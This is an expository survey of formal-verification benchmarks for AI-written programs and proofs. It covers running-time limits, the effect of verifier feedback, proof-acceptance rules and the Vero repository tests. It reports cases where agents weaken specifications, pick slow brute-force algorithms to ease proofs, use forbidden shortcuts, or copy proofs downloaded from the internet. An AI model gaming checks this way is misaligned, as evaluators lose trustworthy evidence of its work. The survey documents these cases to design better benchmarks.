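
The description of LeetCode 34 requires an algorithm that runs in logarithmic time, as binary search does. VeriContest's formal specification relates the returned positions to the array and the target but doesn't limit the running time. On an array of 100,000 elements, a left-to-right scan may have to read every element, while the two binary searches need at most 34 loop iterations in total.

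Slow programs are often easier to verify. Li and colleagues compare the proofs for a linear scan and a binary search on a simpler task, finding a target anywhere in a sorted array. A simple induction proves the scan correct without using the fact that the array is sorted. The proof for binary search has to track an interval and its bounds, and show that the target can't lie outside it. An agent that only has to satisfy the verifier is therefore better off choosing the scan.

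### Two programs for one postcondition

Programs that meet the same specification can differ greatly in speed. In AlgoVeri's longest increasing subsequence problem, for example, the postcondition requires only the correct length, which is 3 for [3, 1, 4, 2, 5].

Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, discuss two programs for this problem. The first is VERINA's reference program, which tries both taking and skipping each element:

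```
longest(list, last):
    if list is empty: return 0
    skip = longest(rest of list, last)
    if first element > last:
        return max(skip, 1 + longest(rest of list, first element))
    return skip
```

`last` is the value taken most recently, and it starts out lower than everything in the list. The program has no loop, so its proof uses induction. The statement that serves as an invariant is that `longest(list, last)` equals the length of the longest increasing subsequence of `list` whose values all exceed `last`. Such a subsequence either starts with the first element of `list` or leaves it out. The program tries both, so the cases of the proof match the recursive calls.

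If the list is already in increasing order, each extra element doubles the work. A list of 30 elements takes 2³¹ − 1 calls, or about 2.1 billion.

The second program works backwards from the end of the list. For each position, it stores in a table the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts there. For [3, 1, 4, 2, 5], these lengths are [3, 3, 2, 2, 1]. To fill in the entry for the 1, the program checks the later elements that are larger than 1, takes their largest entry, 2, and adds 1. The answer is the largest entry in the table. For 30 elements, the program reads 465 entries.

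When the program has worked back to position i, its invariant is that for every position j from i onward, `table[j]` is the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts at j. To show that the next step preserves this invariant, the proof must reason about subsequences that the program never builds. Removing the first element of an increasing subsequence leaves either nothing or an increasing subsequence that starts at a later position with a larger value, and the table already holds the maximum length for that position.

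An agent in Ye and colleagues' experiment wrote this second program and proved that it always returns the same answer as the first. The first program tracks the last value taken, while the second tracks positions, so the agent needed a lemma relating the two programs for every remaining part of the list and every possible preceding value. The second program ran more than 4,000 times faster than the first.

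Lean also accepts definitions that give no method for computing the answer, which is worse than a slow program. Once an agent has proved that a correct answer exists, it can use `Classical.choose` to refer to one. Li and colleagues explicitly forbid their agents to do this when the task is to compute the answer.

### Verified programs that run out of time

*AxDafny* measured how often verified programs are too slow for the contests their problems came from. Its benchmark, LCB-Pro-Dafny, has 250 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench-Pro. The agent receives the problem description and a formal specification in Dafny and writes only the program and proof, so the task is not end-to-end synthesis.

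The agent, also called AxDafny, has up to 20 attempts at each problem. After each one, automatic checks look for a weakened specification or a command that skips part of the proof. Dafny then checks the file, and a second model looks for other kinds of cheating. The agent uses this feedback and notes on its earlier attempts to write the next version.

The team compiled the verified easy and medium programs to Python and ran them on LiveCodeBench-Pro's tests, with the original time limits:

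| Split | Problems | Verified | Passed the tests | Exceeded the time limit | Exceeded the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |
| Hard | 50 | 14 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

For comparison, GPT-5.5 verified 13 easy, 14 medium and 2 hard problems with one attempt at each. If the benchmark also required programs to pass the tests, AxDafny's score on the medium problems would fall from 52% to 6%.

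None of the failures was a wrong answer. This is some evidence that the specifications are correct, but a program that runs out of time gives no answer to check. The team found and corrected mistakes in 14 specifications before releasing the benchmark. One mistake allowed a program to choose the same object twice.

The same agent verified 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, an older benchmark. DafnyBench provides the program and leaves out only the proof hints, so the agent can't make its task easier by choosing a slower algorithm.

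#### How much of this is due to Python

The team attributes the slow programs to specifications that don't limit running time and to the overhead of compiling Dafny to Python. For example, Dafny's sets and maps become library code that can be slower than Python's own sets and maps. The team wrote faster replacements for some of this code but didn't measure the remaining overhead.

A program can miss the time limit because it compiles to slow code or because its algorithm is inefficient. Suppose the limit is 2 seconds and the input has 100,000 elements. An efficient program that takes 5 million steps needs 0.05 seconds at 100 million steps per second, but 5 seconds if compilation makes it 100 times slower. A program that compares every pair of elements takes about 5 billion steps, which needs about 50 seconds even at the higher speed.

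At least 6 of the 52 verified medium programs use a fast enough algorithm, and possibly all of them do. The team could narrow this range by compiling the programs to C++ or Java, which Dafny also supports, or by timing them on inputs of increasing size. If doubling the input roughly doubles the time, the algorithm is probably fast enough and the slowness comes from overhead. If the time goes up fourfold or more, the algorithm is probably too slow.

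VeriContest provides some evidence from Rust rather than Python. Xie and colleagues found almost no timeouts when models wrote code from the description alone. When the models also received the formal specification, Claude Opus 4.7 exceeded the time limit on 42 of the 1,006 problems and GPT-5.5 on 24. Xie and colleagues suggest that models turn phrases such as "for all" and "there exists" directly into code that checks every possibility. The task didn't require a proof, so the models weren't choosing slow programs to make a proof easier.

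Formal specifications can therefore lead to slow programs even without Python. But this happened on only 2% to 4% of VeriContest's problems, while 85% of AxDafny's verified medium programs exceeded the time limit. Much of the difference may come from Python overhead, harder problems, or AxDafny's agent having to prove its programs correct.

### Requiring a fast program

#### Limits on execution time

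VeriContest's limit of one second per test also applies to the end-to-end task. The reference programs met the time and memory limits of LeetCode or Codeforces as well. A limit like this is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to judge the code. It would reject the exhaustive search above if any test contained an increasing list of moderate length.

A time limit can't show how a program's running time grows. A Rust program can scan 100,000 numbers in well under a millisecond, so a scan would pass the time limit for LeetCode 34 as easily as binary search, even though the problem description requires logarithmic time. The result also depends on the machine, so VeriContest Lite leaves out problems with slow reference programs to make a slower or busier computer less likely to change the score.

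#### Target complexities

A designer can instead state how the running time should grow with the size of the input. Feng, Kurin and colleagues did this for 50 LeetCode problems in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026). They chose 15 by hand while developing their system, LeetProof, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to select the other 35. The problems have simple inputs and need no complex data structures. Claude suggested a target growth rate for each problem based on its input limits, and the team checked them all by hand.

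LeetProof writes programs with loops in Velvet, a verifier built inside Lean. With GPT-5.2 and a budget of $5 per problem to write both the program and its proof, it fully proved 28 of the 50. A simpler system that wrote Lean functions directly proved 17. These figures count programs that meet their functional specifications. Feng and colleagues don't report measuring or proving that the programs also meet the targets, so the comparison doesn't show whether one system wrote faster programs.

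One of their examples, a test for primes, shows that a faster algorithm can require extra proof. The specification counts divisors by trying every number up to n, while the program stops at √n. For n = 1,000,000,007, the program tries about 31,600 candidates instead of a billion. Lean's automation proved 14 of the 15 verification conditions. The remaining one required a separate proof that checking up to √n is enough, which a program that counted every divisor would not have needed.

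Requiring a particular algorithm or running time has little effect unless someone checks the result. Li and colleagues added such a requirement to each VERINA and AlgoVeri task because agents sometimes met the specifications with exponential-time programs. In their system, a language model checks whether the finished program follows the instruction. Zhao and colleagues use a similar check in AlgoVeri because bubble sort and the much faster merge sort satisfy the same specification. A model can detect a linear scan where the task requires binary search, even if both run quickly. But it can miss less obvious inefficiencies, such as a loop that removes the first element of an array on every pass and so shifts all the others.

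#### Proofs of cost

The strongest guarantee is a proof that limits the number of steps for every valid input. For the first binary search in LeetCode 34, the program could start a counter, `steps`, at 0 and add 1 on each pass. The loop then needs one more invariant:

(hi − lo) × 2^steps ≤ n

The product (hi − lo) · 2^steps never exceeds n. It equals n at the start, when hi − lo = n and steps = 0, and it never increases, because each pass at least halves hi − lo and doubles 2^steps. The loop continues only while hi − lo is at least 1, so 2^steps is at most n before each pass. For n = 100,000, steps is therefore at most 16 before each pass, and the loop makes at most 17 passes. A postcondition that required this bound would rule out a linear scan.

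Such a proof doesn't give a time in seconds, because each step may be fast or slow. The benchmark must also define what counts as a step and ensure that the program counts every one, since a model could otherwise leave out the line that increases the counter. In end-to-end synthesis, the model would also have to write the bound on the number of steps, and the benchmark would need to check that the bound was tight enough.

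*Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) uses language models to propose and prove running-time bounds in Lean for evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidate solutions through random changes and selection. None of the synthesis benchmarks discussed so far requires such proofs.

### The case for leaving speed out

A slow program with a proof of correctness can still be useful. Someone can later write a faster version and show that it meets the same specification by proving that it always gives the same answers. Ye and colleagues tested this step on VERINA's 189 reference programs. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol found faster versions of 156 and proved them equivalent on all valid inputs. For programs like these, a benchmark could reasonably test correctness first and leave speed for later.

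VERINA's programs are mostly short, though, and there was often little room to make them faster. Only 38 became more than twice as fast, and the median speedup was 12%.

Timing is also unreliable. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that timed 500 pairs of identical programs. One program in each pair appeared to be 12% faster on average, and in the top 5% of pairs the apparent speedup reached 91%. Such errors are a good reason not to rank programs by small differences in speed, but they matter much less for a generous time limit meant to catch programs that are thousands of times too slow.

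The main argument for requiring speed is that contest problems can become much easier without it. In the meeting problem, a program could try every possible selection and keep the largest one without overlaps. Its invariant would only have to state that the kept selection is the best one tried so far. The proof could then skip the interesting part of the problem, which is showing that taking the meeting that ends first is always a good choice. Such proofs of optimality were the most common cause of failed attempts during VeriContest's construction, and an agent that could write slow programs might avoid many of them. Ye and colleagues cite *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole Lean repositories, for the related point that having to write proofs can push agents toward simple programs.

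A contest problem's difficulty label, such as "medium", reflects how hard it is to write a program that meets the time limit. If a benchmark drops that limit, the label may not describe the agent's task.

Designers can make time limits more portable by running a reference program on the same machine and allowing, say, ten times as long. VeriContest already has reference programs. LCB-Pro-Dafny provides specifications but no reference programs in Dafny, so its designers would first have to write and verify efficient ones. Until then, publishing verification and execution results separately, as *AxDafny* does, at least lets readers see how many verified programs are fast enough to pass.

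## What verifier feedback and newer models did to measured difficulty

GPT-5.5's proof score of 13.8% on VeriContest comes from single attempts, with no feedback from Verus. Xie and colleagues also tested six models on a smaller set of 200 problems with the same mix of sources and difficulty levels as the full benchmark. In one test, each model made ten independent attempts at every problem. In another, it had up to ten rounds of repair, in which it received its last failed proof and Verus' error messages.

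With independent attempts, GPT-5.5 proved 10.5% of the problems on the first try and 20.5% within ten. With repair, it proved 14.5% after one round and 48.5% after ten. (The repair figures probably start higher because the first round follows an initial attempt, so the model has already had two chances.)

### Why error messages help more than fresh attempts

If GPT-5.5 had a 10.5% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would solve 1 − 0.895¹⁰, or about 67%, of the problems in ten attempts. It solved 20.5% in ten attempts, so its successes must fall mostly on the same problems each time. It keeps failing on the rest, and starting again doesn't remove the cause.

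Error messages can identify many of these causes. On the full benchmark's proof task, syntax errors were the largest group of failures for every model. Another 36% of GPT-5.5's failures broke the rules by changing the specification or the code. That leaves at most 28% in which Verus could parse the program but couldn't verify it.

When a proof fails, Verus points to the step that failed. In GPT-5.5's end-to-end attempt at LeetCode 34, Verus rejected the assertion that every element up to `mid` is less than the target. The model can infer that it needs to use the sorted order at that point, and it can leave the rest of the proof alone. Later rounds of repair help less, though. GPT-5.5 gained 7 percentage points between the first and second rounds but only 1.5 between the ninth and tenth.

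Repair also beat independent attempts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It made almost no difference for the two weakest models. Qwen 3.6 proved 4.0% of the problems with ten rounds of repair and 3.5% with ten independent attempts, a difference of one problem.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested the same Qwen model on 167 difficult mathematics problems in Lean, to separate the effect of the error message from the effect of seeing the failed proof. Qwen had four attempts under each condition:

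| What Qwen received in addition to the theorem | Problems solved (of 167) |
|---|---|
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 |
| Its own failed proof | 18 |
| Its own failed proof and the error message | 40 |
| Its own failed proof and a similar error message from another problem | 27 |
| The error message without the failed proof | 41 |

Qwen did much worse when shown its failed proof, partly because it often copied the proof unchanged. Adding the error message made up for most of this loss, but Qwen still did no better than when it started again. Most of the recovery came on 50 problems where the failed proof used syntax from an older version of Lean. On the other 117, the message raised the number solved only from 10 to 15. A smaller model trained for Lean proofs gained nothing from the messages.

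So repair helps only if the model can use the message and doesn't return to its old proof. Each repair attempt also uses more tokens (the units of text that models process). In a longer test by Li and Li, Qwen's repair prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. VeriContest compares the two methods at equal numbers of attempts, not equal numbers of tokens. But GPT-5.5 does so much better with repair that a few more fresh attempts would be unlikely to close the gap.

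Comparing a single attempt with an agent that repairs its output can't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra tries. *AxDafny*, for instance, reports that its agent verified 56.4% of the contest problems in its benchmark, against 11.6% for GPT-5.5 on its own, but the agent had up to 20 attempts.

### Every VeriContest problem proved in Lean

Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 both feedback and tools. Their verifier, Rust-Prover, turned the 1,007 problems then in VeriContest into 1,325 Lean theorems. Of those problems, 27 had been partly rewritten. Some problems became several theorems because the team stated some parts of the postcondition separately.

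A fixed sequence of Lean tactics was first run on each theorem. An agent then attempted the theorems that remained unproved, with a limit of three hours and 40 official checks per theorem. Between checks, it could run Lean on its drafts any number of times.

The agents proved all 1,325 theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. With three agents working in parallel, the whole run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792. Lean accepted 944 of the proofs at the first official check, and no proof needed more than seven checks.

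In LeetCode 7, for example, the task is to reverse the digits of an integer, or return 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The program moves digits one at a time from `cur` to `res`. For 123, the pair (cur, res) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). The specification defines the correct answer with a recursive function that takes the same steps on numbers of any size. The agent's main invariant was that applying this function to the current pair always gives the final answer, here 321. The agent finished in about two minutes, after three official checks, with about 150 lines of Lean.

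The specification follows the program closely here, so the invariant is easier to find than the one for the meeting problem.

Harder problems took longer and cost more, according to the team's own rough estimate of difficulty:

| Estimated difficulty | Median cost | Median time | Proofs | Mean official checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | $0.87 | 2.4 min | 405 | 1.64 |
| 50–100 | $1.20 | 3.2 min | 253 | 1.36 |
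| 100–200 | $1.39 | 4.0 min | 315 | 1.42 |
| 200–400 | $1.54 | 5.0 min | 220 | 1.36 |
| Over 400 | $2.63 | 8.6 min | 73 | 1.19 |

The hardest group cost three times as much as the easiest but needed no more official checks, probably because the agents found most of their mistakes while running Lean on drafts. When an agent proves everything, difficulty can be measured only by time and cost.

#### Cheaper models

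The team also tested nine models on ten of the theorems at five reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model thinks before it answers. Each model had one session per theorem at each setting, with up to ten official checks.

| Model | Proved at lowest effort | Proved at highest effort | Cost per proof at highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $7.97 |
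| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $2.56 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $2.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.49 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $1.32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | $0.22 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, proved nothing even with the same feedback as the other models, so feedback alone doesn't explain the Lean results.

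Few of these ten theorems were hard, so the team tried Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its lowest effort on the 50 theorems that had taken Opus the longest. It proved all of them, 48 at the first official check, at a median cost of $2.17. In another run over the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, and Opus 5.5 then tried the ones Luna had failed to prove. Luna proved 1,146 and Opus the other 179, for a recorded total of $643. The true cost was somewhat higher because some of Luna's sessions left no record.

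Finally, the team gave Claude Haiku 5.5 the ten theorems that had cost the most in that run. It proved all ten at the two highest settings, but at the lowest it gave up on each within about two minutes. An agent giving up is therefore poor evidence that it cannot prove a theorem, let alone that the theorem is false.

### What counts as a proof

An agent that can edit files could make its task easier by changing the theorem or assuming what it has to prove. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore accept a Lean proof only if:

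- the theorem and the generated program are identical, byte for byte, to the originals;
- the proof depends on no axioms except Lean's three standard ones, which are general logical principles;
- the proof passes again in a clean copy of the project.

The rule about axioms excludes `sorry`, because Lean records a skipped proof as an extra axiom. It also excludes `native_decide`, which relies on the result of running compiled code. The run that started with GPT-6 Luna used the same rules except for the recheck in a clean copy. Ganguly and colleagues apply similar rules to EasyProver, their system for proving Lean theorems. They freeze everything up to the end of the theorem's statement, and a separate program checks the finished file.

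Verus needs different checks because its proofs are mixed in with the code. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) compares each submission with the original project to confirm that the executable code and specifications are unchanged. The target function and everything it depends on, including functions the agent added, may not use `assume` or mark a function as trusted without checking it.

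These rules don't prevent copying, because a copied proof is still valid. In a preliminary test for *SeVerus*, GPT-6 Sol had internet access, and in 11 attempts it downloaded the original project and copied its proofs. The team discarded those results and repeated the test without internet access.

### A closer comparison in Verus

The Lean run differed from the original VeriContest test in its model, feedback and verifier. The agents also had the problem descriptions, worked examples and other accepted proofs. To make a closer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 on VeriContest's own proof task in Verus. They used the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, all over 500 lines, and allowed ten attempts and three hours per problem. Opus received the specification, the code and the error messages, but no other tools.

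It proved 49 of the 50, and 18 of them at the first attempt. The median proof took 6.1 minutes and cost $0.92.

| Model and problems | First attempt | With error messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 200 representative problems | 10.5% | 48.5%, ten rounds of repair |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 50 problems with the longest reference proofs | 36% | 98%, up to ten attempts |

Both the newer model and the feedback seem to have raised success rates. Opus 5.5's first-attempt rate is more than three times GPT-5.5's, even though it was probably given harder problems. The 95% Wilson interval for 18 out of 50 is 24% to 50%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The error messages account for most of the remaining improvement.

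Some of the gain could come from memory, because the Verus reference proofs have been public since May 2026 and Opus 5.5 is newer than that. It failed on the first attempt at 32 of the 50 problems, so it probably wasn't reproducing most of the proofs word for word, but it may have remembered useful invariants. Memory is less of a concern for the Lean run, because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before it. A remembered Verus invariant could still have helped, but the agent would have had to build a new proof around it.

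### VERINA and other benchmarks that test only proofs

The best model that Ye and colleagues tested on VERINA's proof task in 2025 proved 4.9% of the statements at the first attempt. Little more than a year later, in 2026, EasyProver had proved or refuted all 189.

This also settled whether the harder tasks could be solved at all. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring? (2026)* reports that VERINA's 46 reference proofs are all for the easier of its two groups of tasks, so the harder group has none, and that the median program with a reference proof is one line long.

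Progress was uneven across systems. In January 2026, a month after Harmonic announced Aristotle's 160 proofs, *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark (2026)* reported that this general-purpose model, with 16 rounds of repair, only roughly matched the 11% that specialised provers had achieved in the original tests. The model failed, for example, to prove that a program changes two elements of an array and leaves the others unchanged. The post notes that Dafny can prove this automatically, so some of the difficulty came from having to write the proof in Lean.

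EasyProver runs on Claude Fable 5, which has no special training for the task. Its first agent hands parts of a proof to other agents, which send back only their results. Their failed attempts therefore don't fill up the first agent's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. The hardest proofs used more than 300 of these extra agents. Ganguly and colleagues didn't test Fable 5 with ordinary access to Lean, so it's unknown how much this setup helped. Opus 5.5 proved all of VeriContest with a simpler setup, but VeriContest contains different problems.

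EasyProver also resolved all 77 tasks in AlgoVeri when given the programs. Other benchmarks that test mainly proofs have also been solved or nearly solved, including CLEVER once its faulty entries are excluded. Bursuc and colleagues reported that success on pure verification tasks in Dafny rose from 68% to 96% in a year. On VeruSAGE-Bench, which has 849 proof tasks from real Verus projects, Silva and colleagues cite a 93.9% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, at an average cost of $13.65 per task.

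These benchmarks are at or near saturation, the point at which strong systems solve nearly every valid problem and scores no longer distinguish them. Logical Intelligence, another company, also reports 100% on VERINA, so the benchmark can't show whether that company's system or EasyProver is better.

### The end-to-end score is still from spring models

The results from Rust-Prover and EasyProver are for tasks that supply both the specification and the program. The best published end-to-end score on VeriContest still appears to be GPT-5.5's 6.76%, from one attempt without feedback. Nobody seems to have published an end-to-end VeriContest score for an agent using a model from late 2026. The system built by Vempaty and colleagues comes closest to such a test, with about 7.8% of its attempts on LeetCode problems passing every check.

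Better proofs alone can't bring the end-to-end score to 100%. GPT-5.5 wrote correct specifications for 57% of the problems, so even with perfect programs and proofs it would have scored about 57%.

Verifier feedback is also less useful for specifications, because a specification that is too loose doesn't cause an error. Miranda and colleagues found that repeated correction raised scores on VeriBench by 14.3% over single attempts, but the agents' coverage of the reference theorems stayed low.

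*When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (Agrawal, 2026) shows that a verifier can accept many incorrect programs when the specification is loose. Claude Sonnet 5 made three attempts to write a short verified program for each of 16 VeriContest problems. Given the full specification, it succeeded in 44 of 48 attempts. Agrawal then removed or weakened one postcondition in each problem. Verus accepted 42 of the 48 new programs, but only 14 still passed when Agrawal restored the original requirement.

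Feedback can even make gaps in a specification harder to find. Agrawal asked four models for programs that satisfied a weakened specification but gave wrong answers, since these would reveal what was missing. The models found one in 59% of cases when they made three independent attempts, but in only 27% when they received feedback after each attempt. The feedback seems to have pushed them towards correct programs. The effect didn't appear in similar tests with Dafny and Lean, so it may be specific to this setup.

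### What a claim about difficulty has to state

In spring 2026, it was fair to say that VeriContest's proofs were too hard for the best models given a single attempt and no feedback. By October, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, could prove even the theorems that had cost the most in an earlier run, though the problems had hardly changed. Anyone who claims that a task is hard for AI should therefore report the model, the date, the number of attempts, the feedback, and the limits on time and cost. They should also state which parts of the task the benchmark supplies and which verifier checks the result.

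The number of attempts means little without the number of agents, effort level and spending limit for each attempt. EasyProver's result on VERINA counts as one attempt per task, but an attempt can involve hundreds of agents. GPT-6 Luna proved none of the ten sample theorems at low effort and eight at the highest effort. In *SeVerus*, GPT-6 Sol had a limit of $5 per attempt and spent nearly all of it on the hardest tasks it completed, so a higher limit might have let it solve more.

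Serbanuta and colleagues report that in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest reference proofs, within ten attempts and three hours each, at a median cost of $0.92. The model had access to the specification, the code and Verus' error messages.

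## Tasks that current agents still do not complete

Most of the agents' proofs described in the previous section were about single functions. In 2026, agents still failed many tests based on larger programs, which consist of many functions that depend on each other. These tests rarely include some kinds of software, such as concurrent programs.

### Whole repositories

*Vero* tests agents on 43 software repositories, each rewritten as a Lean project with several files. Thirty come from Python libraries and 13 from projects already verified in Dafny, Verus or Coq (now Rocq). The 43 repositories have 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove, or about 17 functions and 63 specifications per repository. Agents receive the specifications, so Vero doesn't test whether they can write them.

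A specification can involve several functions. In a small bank example, if an account doesn't exist yet, creating it and then reading its balance must give 0. This specification relates the functions that look up an account, create one and read its balance.

In the main test, the agent writes both the functions and the proofs. In the proof-only test, it receives reference programs. It has 90 minutes per repository in either test. It gets credit only if it proves every specification, because an unproved one may hide a bug and easy ones can inflate a partial score.

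| Agent | Repositories solved, code and proof | Specifications proved, code and proof | Repositories solved, proof only | Specifications proved, proof only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh effort | 27 | 87.3% | 25 | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 59.5% | 10 | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 65.0% | 6 | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 47.0% | 2 | 45.7% |

GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort finished 27 repositories because its failures were concentrated in a few of the others. If it had an independent 87.3% chance of proving each specification, it would almost never finish a repository with 63 of them. In the main test it left 343 specifications unproved, 327 of them in ten repositories that no agent solved in either test. It missed only one to four specifications in each of six other repositories, and it finished all six in the proof-only test. No other agent solved a repository that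 GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort missed in both tests.

These scores date from August 2026, so GPT-5.5's 27 may no longer be the best score. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are now available, and Yao and colleagues used Vero tasks to evaluate a newer prover in October.

### Missing invariants and long chains of lemmas

One of the ten unsolved repositories is a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) called PiggyBank, which collects money until its owner "smashes" it. All four agents proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications in both tests. Those 17 each concern a single call; for example, smashing must fail if anyone but the owner tries it. The other six concern every state the blockchain can reach, or a whole sequence of states.

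One of the six says that whenever the contract has no outgoing payments waiting, the balance in its own records equals the balance that the blockchain holds for it. Suppose someone inserts 5 coins, and that smashing sets the recorded balance to 0 and queues a payment of 5:

| Moment | Contract's record | Payments waiting | Blockchain's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the deposit | 5 | 0 | 5 |
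| After smashing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| After the payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with a loop, the proof needs an invariant, but this one has to stay true after every action anyone can take on the blockchain. One that works is that the blockchain's balance equals the contract's record plus the waiting payments. When no payments are waiting, this gives the specification. "The two balances are equal" doesn't work as the invariant because it is false in the middle row.

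Several specifications in a repository often depend on the same invariant, so an agent that misses it fails all of them. In the 82 runs that solved a repository, agents usually put most of the proof into shared lemmas. In 80 of those runs, at least one lemma helped prove two or more specifications.

Lemmas can also depend on other lemmas. If a proof uses lemma A, and the proof of A uses lemma B, the chain has a depth of two. The Vero team measured this depth in the proofs of repositories that GPT-5.5 had solved in the proof-only test, then checked how often the other seven runs proved the same specifications:

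| Depth in GPT-5.5's proof | Proved by other runs, code and proof | Proved by other runs, proof only |
|---|---|---|
| No helper lemma | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| Four or more | 50.6% | 39.1% |

This comparison excludes the ten unsolved repositories because it requires a complete set of proofs. The low rates at greater depths may also come partly from the time limit, since an agent has to prove the first lemmas in a chain before it can finish the last.

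GPT-5.5's longest set of proofs shows what building such a chain involves. The model verified a smart contract that records deposits in a tree, proving all 79 specifications with 99 helper lemmas and about 6,000 lines of proof. One specification requires that processing a batch of deposits give the same result as making them one at a time. Induction on that statement alone fails because each step also depends on the previous deposits having left the tree in a valid state, with its height and other settings unchanged. The agent therefore proved five facts together. In an earlier evaluation, the same model at the same effort left seven of the 79 specifications unproved, all for lack of one lemma, so an agent that misses a lemma in one run may find it in another.

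Specifications about complete coverage failed most often, at 47.1%. They require an output to account for all the relevant inputs. For example, a program that orders tasks by their dependencies must not leave any task out. An agent can't prove this by checking the cases of a single call, and usually needs induction over the whole input.

Specifications also failed more often if they used a definition supplied by the benchmark (by 14.9 percentage points) or called the same function repeatedly (by 11.7 points). Merely involving several functions or another file made little difference. A repository's difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the reasoning it requires than on the number of files.

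#### When agents get stuck

Agents usually settled on their programs early and spent the rest of the time on proofs, even when changing the program would have helped. In a repository about polynomials, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a function and then had to prove that it matched the benchmark's definition, which it tried to do in 16 separate files. It could have copied the benchmark's definition into its program, which would have made the proof trivial.

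Some agents ran out of time before they reached the hard parts. Opus 4.8 had written a median of 195 lines of proof after 30 minutes of the main test, while GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort had written 833 after two minutes. Opus and Sonnet did not attempt a proof for about 78% of the specifications they left unproved. A longer time limit might have raised their scores considerably.

Moving GPT-5.5 from medium to xhigh effort also raised the number of repositories solved from 2 to 27, and roughly tripled the cost of the main test, from $928 to $2,865. The score rose this steeply partly because a repository earns no credit until all its specifications are proved, so proving the last few earns full credit.

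Other failures came from the rules about acceptable proofs. In a repository that converts data to Base58, a way of writing data with 58 characters, GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort used `native_decide` to check each of the 58 cases by running compiled code. Vero doesn't accept this, for the same reason that Serbanuta and colleagues didn't, so 28 of the repository's 53 specifications failed. GPT-5.5 did not prove them to the required standard, but it may still have had some idea why they are true.

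### Auditing the specifications

A single impossible specification would make a whole repository unsolvable, so the Vero team looked for such faults with agents as well as by hand. An agent could submit a Lean proof of any of these claims:

- the reference program fails at least one specification;
- no program can satisfy a particular specification;
- a group of specifications contradict each other, although a program could satisfy any one of them alone.

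One contradiction was in a repository that checks digital certificates. Part of it reads Base64, a text format that uses "=" as padding. One specification required a function to recognise "=" as padding, while another required it to reject every character whose code lies between those of "9" and "A". That range includes "=", so no function could satisfy both. Human reviewers had missed this. The team corrected it by excluding "=" from the second specification.

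The audit found 38 faulty specifications in nine of the 43 repositories. Eighteen mistranslated a definition or its meaning into Lean, and another 17 lacked a necessary condition. For instance, three specifications required the result of combining two lists of bits to have the same length as the first list. This is false when the second list is shorter, because the program cuts the result to the length of the shorter list, so the team added the condition that the lists are equally long. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 faults and Codex found 30, with 25 in common.

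People still had to check the corrections. The team's first corrected version of some specifications about counting bits was also false for extremely long lists, and the second agent caught the mistake. The team then proved in Lean that the reference program satisfies the seven corrected specifications in that repository.

The team corrected all 38 before running the published tests. But 219 specifications remain that no agent has proved, all in the ten unsolved repositories. Vero has no reference proofs in Lean, so a few of the 219 could still be impossible to prove. The largest group, 82 specifications about constructing the real numbers, comes from a project that people had already verified in Coq, so they are probably provable unless the translation to Lean introduced a mistake.

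The audit also can't find specifications that are too loose, since a correct program satisfies those as well. The team relied on human review to find them.

### Solving a repository with a slower program

Vero's specifications don't limit running time, and agents sometimes took advantage of this. One repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference program is 409 lines of Lean and uses the Hungarian algorithm, which improves an assignment step by step. GPT-5.5, at both effort levels, and Claude Opus 4.8 instead wrote programs that try every possible assignment and keep the best.

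Trying every assignment makes optimality much easier to prove, as trying every selection did in the meeting problem. All three runs proved all 19 specifications for this simpler program. For the reference program, each run proved only 12, and the other seven concerned optimality and related bounds on the cost. But ten workers and ten jobs have about 3.6 million possible assignments, and twenty of each have more than two billion billion, so the simpler program is practical only for small inputs.

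In a library of sorted collections, GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort replaced binary search with a linear scan and proved all 49 specifications. It proved only 24 of them with the reference program. If Vero had required programs about as efficient as the originals, these two repositories would not have counted, and GPT-5.5's score would have been at most 25 instead of 27.

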